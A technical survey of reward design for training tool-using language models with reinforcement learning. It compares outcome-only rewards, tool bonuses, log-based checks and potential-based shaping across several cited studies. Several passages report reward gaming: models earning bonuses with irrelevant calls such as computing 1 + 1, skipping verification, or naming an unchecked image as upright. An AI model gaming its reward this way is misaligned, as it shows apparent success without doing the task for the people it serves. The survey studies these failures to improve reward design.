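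After fine-tuning on about 2,000 worked examples, the agents trained on 165 tasks. Their rollouts grew longer and then levelled off at 21 to 23 turns. The largest agent, a 32-billion-parameter model, improved from 58.9% to 72.6% on retail tasks and from 36.0% to 46.5% on airline tasks. Over the same period, the reward kept the agents making essential calls, but they made fewer calls to three optional, general-purpose tools: a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts, and one that hands the customer to a human.

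Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the completed task, partly to avoid reward hacking. Other designs reward correct formatting, matching the expected tool name, or the share of calls that run without error. A model can score well on these measures without helping the customer, and it may avoid useful experiments because failed calls can lower its reward. With a reward for only the completed task, a well-formed call isn't rewarded by itself, and any sequence of calls that completes the task is acceptable.

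The argument is sound for call syntax, but Zhao and colleagues didn't train a comparison agent with one of the more complicated rewards. The original benchmark also required agents to tell customers certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement from their reward because they found that it made correct tool use harder to learn, so an agent can earn full reward without answering the customer's question.

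In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for outcome-only training. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday applications in which an agent writes and runs Python over dozens of turns. Automatic tests then check the state of the applications, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if every test passes. Training on only 90 tasks raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 22.8% to 79.5% on the standard test set. Its leaderboard entry, which allowed more turns at test time, scored 86.9%, the highest when they submitted it in February 2026. A similar method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 31.3% to 47.9% on a software-repair benchmark, although the reward there also subtracted 0.2 for attempts that produced no usable patch.

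In their view, many apparent failures of outcome-only reward come from sampling too few rollouts. At a 5% success rate, raising the group size from 8 to 32 increases the share of groups that give a signal from 34% to 81%. Pu and colleagues retrained the model with one change at a time to see what mattered:

| Change to the training method | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch of rollouts instead of one | −17.4 |
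| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drifting from the starting model | −7.0 |
| No tasks from the hardest level | −6.0 |
| Partial credit for passing some of the tests | −1.8 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the run with groups of eight also saw only a quarter as many rollouts, so its loss isn't due to group size alone. Pu and colleagues treat the effect of partial credit as only suggestive. Partial credit still rewards the outcome, because it depends on the final state of the applications and not on the tool log, so the experiment doesn't show how a log-based reward would have performed.

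Unreliable software had a surprisingly large effect. Similar runs stalled at about 47% before Pu and colleagues fixed their training servers, and comparable methods later reached 73–74%. They now discard rollouts that fail because of a server fault, but still give a 0 to an agent that crashes its own program. Discarding those rollouts matters even more when a model can answer directly, because counting server faults as wrong answers discourages it from using tools, just as turn limits can.

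Pu and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks where an agent runs code and a program can check the result. They don't extend it to web browsing or open-ended research.

### Does the gap between $p_1$ and $p_0$ explain the direction?

According to the formula in the previous section, calls should become more common if they lead to right answers more often than direct answers do. None of these studies measured both success rates for the same model at the start of training. The nearest available figures are these:

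| Study | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Tool use during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 58.1%, after training with the zoom blocked | 59.9%, after training with a tool bonus | Fell from 20% to 2% of rollouts |
| *Learning to Use Tools* | 26.4%, before reinforcement learning | 35.8%, before reinforcement learning | Rose to about one call per rollout |
| *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* | About 18%, after training | About 33%, after training | Rose in all three models |
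| Zhao and colleagues | Near 0, since most tasks need the database | 36.0% and 58.9%, before reinforcement learning | Rose to 21–23 turns |
| Pu and colleagues | Near 0, since tasks need code | 22.8%, before training | Averaged about 42 turns |

The last four rows fit the formula, since tools offered a clear advantage and the models kept using them or used them more. The first row is harder to interpret, because a 1.8-point advantage for zooming should have slightly increased calls, yet they collapsed. But that difference compares two separately trained models at the end of training, when one had practised only direct answers and the other had practised zooming. Early in training, zooming may well have been less accurate than answering directly. If so, the model stopped zooming before it learned to do it well, though judging by the final figures it probably lost little accuracy. The formula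 is therefore compatible with the collapse, but the evidence doesn't confirm it.

The competition-mathematics figures are for ReTool-32B, which had already been trained this way. They combine the results that *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports for easy and hard AIME problems. On GSM8K, a set of much simpler school problems, access to the interpreter lowered the same model's accuracy from about 95% to 89%. A model can evidently learn to call a tool where it helps and then also call it on questions where it lowers accuracy.

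The study also estimated $p_0$ for individual questions by sampling 1,024 direct answers to each. The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, most on questions the model answered correctly 20–40% of the time without it, and tended to hurt once that figure passed about 80%. Yet the model still made about 2.2 calls per question on those where its direct answers were almost always right. ReTool-32B didn't consistently make fewer calls on questions it could already answer either, so its training hadn't taught it to be selective.

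The formula covers only the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. The number of calls depends on what each further call adds, so an agent can benefit greatly from its first call and still make many unnecessary calls after it.

A better test could use data that training software already records. For each question, researchers could compare the success rates of rollouts with and without tool calls at every stage of training. They would need to compare within questions because a model that calls its tool mainly on hard questions would otherwise make the tool look harmful. They would also need to decide at random whether the model may use its tool in a given rollout, to rule out confirming calls like those in Countdown.

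### When GRPO itself breaks down

A run can also fail because the optimisation becomes unstable, which is a different problem from tool-use collapse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine, using GRPO and a final-answer reward, following the earlier system Search-R1. The reward collapsed within 300 steps in all four models they tested. In the two smaller models, which they tracked in detail, the rate of valid searches stayed nearly constant while the models' text degenerated into nonsense.

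Deng and colleagues trace the breakdown to good searches in rollouts that end in a wrong answer. By step 140 of one run, the first search in about 60% of wrong rollouts found the same documents as the first search in a right one. GRPO discourages these good searches along with the wrong answers. Right rollouts push the other way, but wrong rollouts have an especially strong effect when the model assigns their tokens low probability. The probability of right rollouts can then fall even as the reward rises. This makes the model less confident, which strengthens the effect of later wrong rollouts until the updates become enormous.

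Their remedy penalizes updates that make an action less likely if the action comes from a rollout with a zero or positive advantage. With the penalty, training remained stable, and the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on seven question sets rose to 0.480, from 0.350 at the best point before collapse. The reward stayed the same, so rewarding only the final answer was not enough by itself to cause the breakdown.

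However, stable training doesn't guarantee enough tool use. One 3-billion-parameter model tended to search only once per question. Deng and colleagues weakened the penalty's protection of the model's final-answer tokens to discourage it from answering too early. Its average score then rose from 0.360 to 0.440.

Both problems can reduce the number of calls. In a GRPO run from *Learning to Use Tools*, for example, reward and calculator use collapsed together after about 30 steps. The paper attributes this to unstable division by the standard deviation within each group, but it didn't test that explanation separately, and the run also differed from the others in settings such as sampling temperature. Accuracy is the most useful way to tell the two problems apart. It rose as the calls disappeared in the experiment on spatial questions, whereas in the GRPO run the reward fell with them. Entropy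 is less reliable, because it rose sharply before the search models collapsed but fell to very low levels when Pu and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

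## What can a reward read from the tool log, and how does each choice change the incentive?

Developers have built many kinds of reward from the tool log, from a flat bonus for any call to a second model that judges every search. All of them need a log that the model can't write to, but they differ in what the developer must supply and in what they leave unchecked:

| What the reward checks | What the developer must supply | What stays unchecked |
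|---|---|---|
| Number of valid calls | A bonus size and a cap | Whether any call was relevant |
| A minimum number of calls | A threshold that suits the task | Which calls made up the minimum |
| Match with reference calls | The right calls for every step | Other valid routes, and the final answer |
| Agreement between calls and recorded results | A label for whether the task needs the tool | Whether the calculation was relevant |
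| A learned score for each call | Labelled calls and a judge model | The judge's own errors |
| A call that produced or checked the answer (log gate) | A rule that links calls to answers | Whether the answer needed the call |
| The environment's end state | An environment that resets, and the expected result | Calls that only read information |

The reward in the last row is based on checking the environment itself, but some developers combine it with a log-based reward. In every case, the effect on tool use depends on how much the reward changes the advantage of calling a tool over answering directly. That change is easiest to calculate for a flat bonus.

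### How large does a tool bonus have to be?

In the earlier example, direct answers were right 60% of the time ($p_0 = 0.60$) and tool calls led to a right answer 58% of the time ($p_1 = 0.58$). Suppose the developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for calling the tool. If the model gets the bonus whether or not its answer is right, calling earns 0.58 + 0.1 = 0.68 on average, against 0.60 for a direct answer. If it gets the bonus only when its answer is right, calling earns 0.58 × 1.1 = 0.638. A log gate cuts the reward for direct answers to 0, right or wrong, while calling still earns 0.58.

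All three make calling the better choice here. In general, a bonus $b$ does so when

$$\text{independent:}\quad p_1 + b > p_0 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; b > p_0 - p_1$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad p_1(1+b) > p_0 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; b > \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_1}$$

With the example's numbers, the break-even bonus is 0.02 if independent and about 0.034 if conditional. The two move apart quickly as the model's calls get worse:

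| Malformed calls | $p_1$ | Break-even, independent | Break-even, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.034 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

A conditional bonus therefore gives the weakest incentive to call the tool when the model most needs practice with it. A log gate favours calling whenever $p_1$ is above zero, and its incentive is stronger than the independent bonus's. At a call rate of 2%, the gradient from the second section is about 0.011 under the gate and about 0.0016 under an independent bonus of 0.1. But if no rollout in a group contains a call, the gate gives them all 0, and the model learns nothing from the group, not even which direct answers were right.

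The same inequalities show how much accuracy a model can lose and still gain reward. Suppose the model always answers a question correctly without the tool, so $p_0 = 1$. With an independent bonus of 0.1, calling the tool earns more reward if the answer is then right more than 90% of the time. With a conditional bonus of 0.1, the threshold is about 91%. Under a log gate, calling earns more however much it lowers accuracy. A gate is safest when the developer knows that the question needs the tool, or when the user wants a checked answer even if it is somewhat less likely to be right.

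GRPO works with small samples, so a bonus that is large enough on average may not be large enough in a given group. In the earlier group of eight, three of five direct answers were right but only one of three tool rollouts was. Adding a bonus of 0.5 gives these average advantages:

| Reward | Direct answers | Tool rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Independent bonus of 0.5 | −0.18 | +0.29 |
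| Conditional bonus of 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.11 |
| Log gate | −0.38 | +0.63 |

The independent bonus reverses both signs. The direct answers earn 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the tool rollouts earn 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with an overall mean of 0.6875 and a standard deviation of about 0.496. The two failed tool rollouts still have advantages of about −0.38 each, but the successful one now has +1.64, which more than offsets them. The conditional bonus is too small to reverse the signs because its break-even value in this group is 0.8. An independent bonus of 0.1 would also be too small, since the tool rollouts trail by 0.27 in this group rather than 0.02. Under the gate, the three correct direct answers get the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones.

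### Counting the calls

The Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, used an independent bonus that grows with the number of calls. Its training method, SPEAR, gives the model 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a maximum of 1:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu \cdot \min(1,\ 0.1\,n) + R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of valid tool-call turns. The outcome reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and correct formatting adds 0.1. The weight $\mu$ starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to 0 over the first 200 training steps.

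Because right and wrong answers are 2 points apart, the example needs rescaling. Leaving out the format reward, a direct answer earns an average of 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, and calling earns 0.16 before the bonus. If only the well-formed 60% of calls count as valid, one call per rollout adds an average of 0.06, bringing the total to 0.22. This is slightly more than a direct answer earns, but the advantage disappears at about step 78 as $\mu$ falls. For calling to earn more after that, the model must have become better at using the tool or have learned to collect the bonus several times per rollout.

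The cap is meant to stop the model from repeating pointless calls. With it, a wrong answer after ten calls scores 0 and never beats a right direct answer, which scores 1. This ordering holds for single rollouts but can fail on average. With the bonus at full weight, a model that makes ten valid calls per rollout and is right with probability $p$ earns an average of $2p - 1 + 1 = 2p$. A model that answers directly with 60% accuracy earns 0.20, so the model that makes ten calls earns more whenever its accuracy is above 10%. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* calls the tool bonus a "double-edged sword", and the bonus's weight decays for this reason.

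A minimum avoids paying for every additional call. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of two coding models with a fixed sequence of checks, in which the first failure sets the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if a tool call is malformed or the format is broken} \\ -0.1 & \text{if the agent exits before making } n_{\min} \text{ tool calls} \\ 0 & \text{if it runs out of time or steps} \\ 1 \text{ or } 0 & \text{if it passes or fails the task's own test} \end{cases}$$

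An agent that solves the task with too few calls gets −0.1, less than it would get for a wrong solution with enough calls. The rule is in effect a log gate that depends only on the number of calls. With $n_{\min} = 1$, a direct answer in the example always earns −0.1, and calling earns about 0.58 if the faulty calls fail only when the software runs them. Poolside tuned the minimum to suppress rollouts in which the agent gives up before verifying its solution. Once the agent reaches the minimum, further calls increase the reward only by improving the solution. But the reward counts a test run and a directory listing equally, so an agent could reach the minimum with calls that verify nothing.

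Poolside applies a separate penalty of −0.05 when a call causes an error, and assigns it only to the tokens of the failed step. Subtracting it from the rollout's total reward would also penalize the successful calls in that rollout.

### Checking what the calls contain

If the developer knows which calls a task requires, the reward can grade each call's details. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compare the model's calls with reference calls and add up three kinds of match. The first is the overlap between the two sets of tool names: the number of names in both, divided by the number in either. The second is the same kind of overlap for the parameter names of each reference call. The third is the number of parameters with exactly the right value. If $r_{\text{match}}$ is the total for the best pairing of calls, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total, then

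$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{match}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

A separate reward of 1 for correct format brings the full range to between −3 and 4.

Suppose that the reference is a single flight search with an origin, a destination and a date. The maximum match is then 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and the correctness rewards are:

| What the model does | Match | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the reference call | 5 | 3.0 |
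| Makes it and also calls an unrelated tool | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Makes it with the wrong date | 4 | 1.8 |
| Calls the right tool without parameters | 1 | −1.8 |
| Makes no call | 0 | −3.0 |

This reward does not depend on the accuracies $p_0$ and $p_1$. Wherever the reference contains a call, answering directly gets the lowest score, even if the answer is right. The model also gets far more detailed feedback than from a flat bonus, since a wrong date lowers the score less than a missing one. However, the formula does not penalize a second, useless flight search with different arguments, because it treats tool names as a set and its maximum depends only on the reference.

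*ARCHER*, the calculator system from the first section, uses its reference solutions mainly to decide whether a call is desirable at all. If the reference uses the calculator, the model can earn up to 1 for calling it, in the three parts described earlier. If the reference doesn't, the tool reward is 1 for making no calls and 0.8 for making any. *ARCHER* gives the tool reward half the weight of the final answer:

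$$R = 2.0\,R_{\text{out}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{tool}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{proc}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{align}} - P_{\text{len}}$$

The last three terms cover the written solution's structure, its resemblance to the reference and excessive length. The running example uses only the first two terms. A well-formed call earns the full tool reward of 1. A malformed call can still earn 0.4, for the attempt and for the error message that comes back. With 40% of calls malformed, the average tool reward per call is 0.76.

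| | Direct answer | Calculator call |
|---|---|---|
| Reference uses the calculator | 1.20 | 1.92 |
| Reference doesn't use it | 2.20 | 1.96 |

The model is equally accurate in both rows, so the label alone determines which choice gets the higher reward. The labels come from calculator annotations in the written solutions to GSM8K, the set of school problems mentioned earlier. Of its 7,473 training problems, 326 have no annotations, and the software doesn't detect arithmetic written in ordinary prose. On some of these problems, the reward may discourage using the calculator even though the answer depends on arithmetic.

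The largest part of the tool reward, the 0.6 for agreement with the calculator, in practice only separates calls that run from calls that don't. *ARCHER*'s own software writes the result into the record, so any expression that runs will agree. An irrelevant calculation such as 1 + 1 therefore earns as much as the multiplication that the problem requires.

Judging a call's relevance requires something that can interpret the call, such as a language model. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a small language model to score individual calls. They first had a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, judge every call in 10,000 search rollouts on necessity (whether it made real progress on the task) and quality (whether its arguments were sensible). A call that passed both tests was labelled 1, and any other call was labelled 0. For example,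 when a question asked for the nationality of a man's fifth cousin, a search for the man's own nationality failed on quality. Running Python to multiply 8, 0.25, 2 and 0.125 failed on necessity because the calculation is easy to do by hand. Human annotators checked 100 of the labelled rollouts and put the accuracy at 89% for each criterion, so the small model learned from labels with a fair number of mistakes.

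How these scores affect tool use depends on the training algorithm. With PPO, which is older than GRPO and uses a second network to predict rewards, Ma and colleagues add a small independent bonus at the end of each call, equal to 0.05 times the call's score. If the model's calls score 0.5 on average, the bonus for one call raises the value of calling in the running example from 0.58 to 0.605, barely above the 0.60 for a direct answer.

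With GRPO, they instead compare first calls only with other first calls in the group, second calls with second calls, and so on:

$$\hat r_{g}^{\,i} = \frac{\tilde r_{g}^{\,i} - \text{mean}(\tilde R^{\,i})}{\text{std}(\tilde R^{\,i})}$$

Here $\tilde r_g^{\,i}$ is the judge's score for call $i$ in rollout $g$, and $\tilde R^{\,i}$ is the set of scores for that turn across the group. The normalised scores average zero at every turn, so they reward good calls over bad ones but add no incentive, on average, to call a tool. They can still help indirectly, since better calls raise $p_1$.

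Ma and colleagues also tried normalising all the calls in a group together. Later calls tend to score lower because errors accumulate, so this version penalised long sequences, and the trained model averaged 2.36 calls per question, against 2.72 with turn-by-turn normalisation. A score for quality alone raised the average to almost four. Even when a judge reads every call, the number of calls depends heavily on how the developer defines and normalises the score.

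### Checking the end state instead

For tasks that change something, the developer can check the result and ignore the calls. Poolside does this for its command-line tasks by testing the final state of the agent's container. Like the database checks used by Zhao and colleagues, this is a final-answer reward, so it doesn't detect calls that only read data. If a user asks for the cheapest flight without booking one, the database ends up the same whether the agent searches carefully or does nothing.

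Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, combine the two approaches. They built 85 simulated services with working databases and trained agents on them with

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures the match with a reference sequence of calls, $R_{\text{state}}$ compares the final databases, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes unnecessarily long sequences. They argue that neither comparison is enough by itself. Two lookups can often run in either order, and an argument such as the maximum number of search results may not matter, so a strict match with the reference would mark some valid solutions as wrong. Their software also marks arguments whose values don't affect correctness.

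With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no length penalty, the agent that does nothing in the flight question still gets 0.5 for leaving the database unchanged, while the agent that makes the reference search gets 1. In a booking task, an agent that reaches the right final state by an unusual route, and matches only half of the reference, gets 0.75. Combining the checks reduces the scoring error each would make alone but doesn't eliminate it.

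Xu and colleagues trained models with five values of $\alpha$ and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. Accuracy peaked at 41.38% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and was lower when they used only one of the two comparisons. This supports mixing the two, at least for tasks in which some calls change a database and others only read it.

### Why can a tool bonus change which policy is best?

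Adding rewards during training to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and a theorem from 1999 describes when it is safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state $s$ of a task. For a language model, the state is everything in its context so far. Each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ then earns an additional reward of

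$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. They prove that adding $F$ preserves the optimal policy, whatever potential the developer chooses.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Over a whole rollout from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

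In a task that ends, the potential must be zero in every final state. The total shaping reward is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the question. This changes the reward of every rollout for that question by the same amount, so the ranking of the rollouts stays the same.

Suppose a developer sets the potential to 0 before the model's first tool call and to 0.1 after it. The model gains 0.1 when it first calls a tool, then loses 0.1 when it submits its answer, because the final state has potential 0. With a plain tool bonus, the model keeps the 0.1, so the theorem doesn't apply. If direct answers are always right and tool rollouts are right 95% of the time, a bonus of 0.1 given whether or not the answer is right raises the expected reward for calling a tool to 1.05, compared with 1.00 for answering directly, so the less accurate policy becomes optimal.

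Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the task. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, their proof relies on an assumption about how the task moves between states. Other added rewards don't always make a worse policy optimal. For example, if calling the tool is already the most accurate choice on every question, it remains the best choice when a plain bonus is added for the first call. Skalse and colleagues (2022) extend the result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by describing every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a particular task.

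*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to convert bonuses that encourage exploration into the safe form. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training. Converting tool bonuses may not be as simple.

But the conversion doesn't help with GRPO in its usual form. A potential-based bonus adds the same total to every rollout for a question, so subtracting the group's average cancels it and leaves the advantages unchanged. The conversion can help only algorithms that estimate the value of intermediate states. With one advantage per rollout, a bonus can raise the tool-use rate only by changing how rollouts compare with each other, and the theorem doesn't cover bonuses that do this. SPEAR's decaying weight is one way to avoid this problem. After step 200,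 its reward depends only on the outcome and the format, so the bonus can affect what the model has practised by then but no longer affects which policy gets the highest reward.

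## Did rewarding logged steps bring tool calls back?

Several experiments have restored tool calls by adding rewards based on the tool log. But the extra calls didn't always improve the answers, and only one of the experiments below clearly tested whether the model kept calling tools after those rewards ended.

The studies below add terms to a final-answer reward or replace it, and most of them change something else as well. None is a clean test, which would train the same model twice with the same task and tools and change only whether the reward comes from the tool log or from a check of the submitted answer.

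### The closest comparison

*Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It describes using GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Freebase, a large database of linked facts. The model can look up which relations lead into or out of an entity, or which entities lie at the other end of a relation. Entities appear as codes such as m.0d3k14, and a failed lookup returns an empty list with no explanation. The model first imitated 5,000 worked examples. Sun and Kazakov then tried seven reward designs, two of which also changed the training settings or the starting model.

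These are the results for five of the designs, each at a selected checkpoint. The last column counts correct answers that contain an entity returned by a lookup.

| Reward | Calls per question | Right answers | Right and retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 4.96 | 0.1% | – |
| Final answer only | 0–1 | 0% | – |
| Answer, plus valid and relevant calls | 1.00 | 32.5% | 0.03% |
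| Answer, plus varied and non-empty lookups | 2.30 | 32.2% | 3.03% |
| The same, with a stronger penalty for drift | 3.00 | 38.4% | 3.77% |
| Answer, plus varied lookups whose results appear in the answer | 3.00 | 39.5% | 9.57% |

Models trained with log-based rewards still made one to three calls per question, while the model trained with the final-answer reward made at most one. But the final-answer model didn't just learn to skip its tools. None of its 3,531 test outputs had a valid format, so it scored zero whether or not it made a lookup. The starting model almost never produced an exactly right answer, so the final-answer reward had very little to reinforce. Rewards for individual calls could still distinguish between rollouts that all ended in wrong answers. The comparison therefore shows that log-based rewards can get training started, but it is weak evidence about a model that can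 already answer directly.

The table also shows that a model can resume calling tools without benefiting from them. The model rewarded for valid and relevant calls made exactly one lookup per question, always of a type that never returns an empty result. When Sun and Kazakov gave it 16 attempts at each question, the share it solved was 0.4 percentage points lower with tools than without them. With the reward for varied and non-empty lookups, tools raised that share by 14.2 points, but the model's calls soon became malformed and its accuracy fell to nearly zero by training step 250. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept training stable to at least step 400.

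The reward for quoting retrieved results failed more abruptly. Between steps 250 and 300, calls fell from three per question to one and exact accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero, even though the reward was still in force. The same collapse occurred with four different random seeds. Part of the reward was the share of calls that returned something quoted in the answer. A model that makes one lookup and quotes the result gets full credit for that part, while a model that needs three lookups may quote only the last result and get a third of the credit.

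### Practising with tools before answering questions

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* provides the best evidence that calls can outlast their reward. The model in this study can zoom into an image, rotate or flip it, and draw lines or points on it. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- Accuracy only: a reward for the right answer and correct formatting.
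- Conditional tool bonus: an additional reward of 1 if the answer is right and the rollout contains at least one call.
- ToolsRL: 200 steps that reward correct tool use, followed by 200 steps that reward only accuracy and formatting.

In the first stage of ToolsRL, the tasks are about the tools themselves. Given a question about the label on a piece of yellow fabric, for example, the model doesn't have to read the label. It has to zoom in on the fabric and report which crop shows it. The training software compares the crop with a box around the object that the dataset supplies:

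$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the area of the object inside the crop, $FP$ is the crop area outside the object, and $FN$ is the area of the object that the crop misses. A crop that contains the whole object but is four times as large scores 2/(2 + 0.3) = 0.87. If extra area were penalized as heavily as missing area, it would score 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. The study applies a threshold of 0.5, so this crop would earn full reward with the lighter penalty and none with the heavier one.

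For rotated documents, the software checks whether the model has turned the page upright. For charts, it gives partial credit according to how close a line or point is to the right position. The complete reward averages two scores and adds a term for formatting:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_{\text{best}} + R_{\text{chosen}}) + R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{best}}$ is the highest score among the images the model produced in the rollout, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the score of the image it named in its answer.

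#### More calls

The model made about one tool call per question with the accuracy-only reward, and three to five in the second stage of ToolsRL, which no longer rewarded calls. In the study's examples, the accuracy-only model often guessed from the original image or zoomed once without changing its answer. With the conditional bonus, the model made only modestly more calls and often wrote its answer before calling a tool.

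The conditional bonus was large enough to favour tool calls. Leaving formatting aside, it doubled the reward for a right answer, so calling was the better choice unless it cut accuracy by more than half. But the bonus counted only one call per rollout, and it was the same for a call made after the answer. A model that already calls a tool once can get more from the bonus only by answering correctly more often. In *FaithEyes* (2026), a tool reward that depended on a right answer had an even weaker effect, and calls fell towards zero.

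#### Better accuracy, mainly on two tests

The researchers tested each model on 11 sets of questions. Three of the scores and the overall average were:

| Training | Rotated documents | Shrunken infographics | Small-object search | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 55.9 |
| Accuracy only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy and conditional bonus | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 63.4 |
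| Accuracy and tool scores together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 62.3 |
| ToolsRL | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 67.8 |

The conditional bonus helped with rotated documents but lowered the average slightly. ToolsRL raised the average by 3.5 points over accuracy-only training, and two-thirds of that gain came from the rotated documents and the shrunken infographics. On the other nine tests, its lead averaged about 1.4 points. The document test uses the same rotations and flips as the training set, so the largest improvement came on a problem the model had been trained on directly. The first stage also gave the model 200 extra training steps, which may account for some of the gain.

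Rewarding tool use and accuracy at the same time worked worse than rewarding accuracy alone. The researchers report that the model often fell back on reasoning in text, which they blame on conflict between the two objectives. This is a little surprising, since an added reward for good calls should encourage the model to make them. It may have happened because the model's early crops were too poor to earn much reward, while its direct answers were already earning some.

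#### Which parts of the tool reward mattered

Further experiments changed one part of the first stage at a time:

| Change to the first stage | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter penalty for surplus area in a crop | 42.9 → 46.3 | 2.13 → 3.20 |
| Only rotated or flipped documents, with no upright ones | 67.1 → 79.4 | 6.98 → 4.26 |
| Partial credit for lines and points that are nearly right | 37.9 → 39.1 | 2.43 → 2.65 |

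When the training set included upright documents, the model learned to name the original image as the upright one without checking. Removing those documents gave the largest improvement in accuracy and reduced the number of calls. The model rarely placed a point within ten pixels of its target by chance, so it marked points more often with partial credit (0.64 times per question) than with all-or-nothing credit (0.23 times).

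The two halves of the reward had opposite effects on the number of calls. When the researchers rewarded only the best image in the rollout, the model made many redundant calls, because a bad call could never lower its score. When they rewarded only the image named in the answer, it made far fewer calls. Each half alone averaged about 64 on the 11 tests, no better than accuracy-only training, but the two together scored higher.

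#### Calls that continued

Calls generally became more frequent over the 200 steps of ToolsRL's second stage. In the spatial-question experiment by Kim and colleagues, the tool-use rate fell to 2% within 80 steps, so 200 steps should be enough to reveal a collapse that fast. We can't rule out a slower decline, especially as direct answers continue to improve. The result is still encouraging, because the accuracy reward could have removed calls that made answers worse.

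### Small bonuses for any call

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* tested a much smaller conditional bonus, which added 0.1 when the model both cropped an image and answered correctly. The researchers tested their models with and without the crop tool throughout training, so they could count calls that corrected an answer separately from calls that made a correct answer wrong.

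The bonus substantially increased the call rate in Qwen2.5-VL, which had no specific earlier training in cropping. The model called the tool more often both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't, so helpful and harmful calls both became more common. Its success rate after calling the tool on questions it couldn't already answer improved only modestly. The bonus made little difference in Qwen3-VL, which had learned to crop before the experiment. Since the bonus stayed in place throughout, the experiment doesn't show whether the additional calls would have continued without it.

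Figures for Qwen2.5-VL from the run without the bonus suggest why calling the tool more often improved accuracy so little. By the end of training, the model answered 63.4% of questions correctly without the tool. When it called the tool, it corrected 13.2% of the answers it would otherwise have gotten wrong. It also spoiled 4.4% of the answers it would have gotten right, down from 39.8% before training. If those rates applied to every question, calling the tool every time would correct about 4.8 answers in every hundred and spoil about 2.8, a net gain of only about two percentage points.

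The model had room to call the tool more often on difficult questions. The researchers examined 100 questions that it got wrong both with and without access to the tool, and on which it hadn't called the tool when it was available. They judged that it should have called the tool on 82 of them. But in 99 similar failures where the model did call the tool, they found that it had cropped the wrong region in 52 cases and misread a suitable crop in 37. A flat bonus rewards cropping but gives the model no information about where to crop. The first stage of ToolsRL supplies that information.

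*Pixel Reasoner*, which described the "learning trap" mentioned earlier, instead rewards visual operations when they become rare. As a made-up example, suppose the target tool-use rate is 40% and each rollout with a call receives a bonus equal to half the current shortfall. If calling lowers accuracy by 0.02, the bonus offsets the loss when the shortfall is 0.04, so the rate settles near 36%. If calling lowers accuracy by 0.18, the rate settles near 4%. If the loss exceeds 0.20, even the largest possible bonus can't offset it, and calls disappear.

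A bonus of this kind can therefore keep a model practising tool calls when they are slightly worse than direct answers, but not when they are much worse. Because the bonus applies again when calls decline, steady tool use under it doesn't show that the model would keep calling tools without it.

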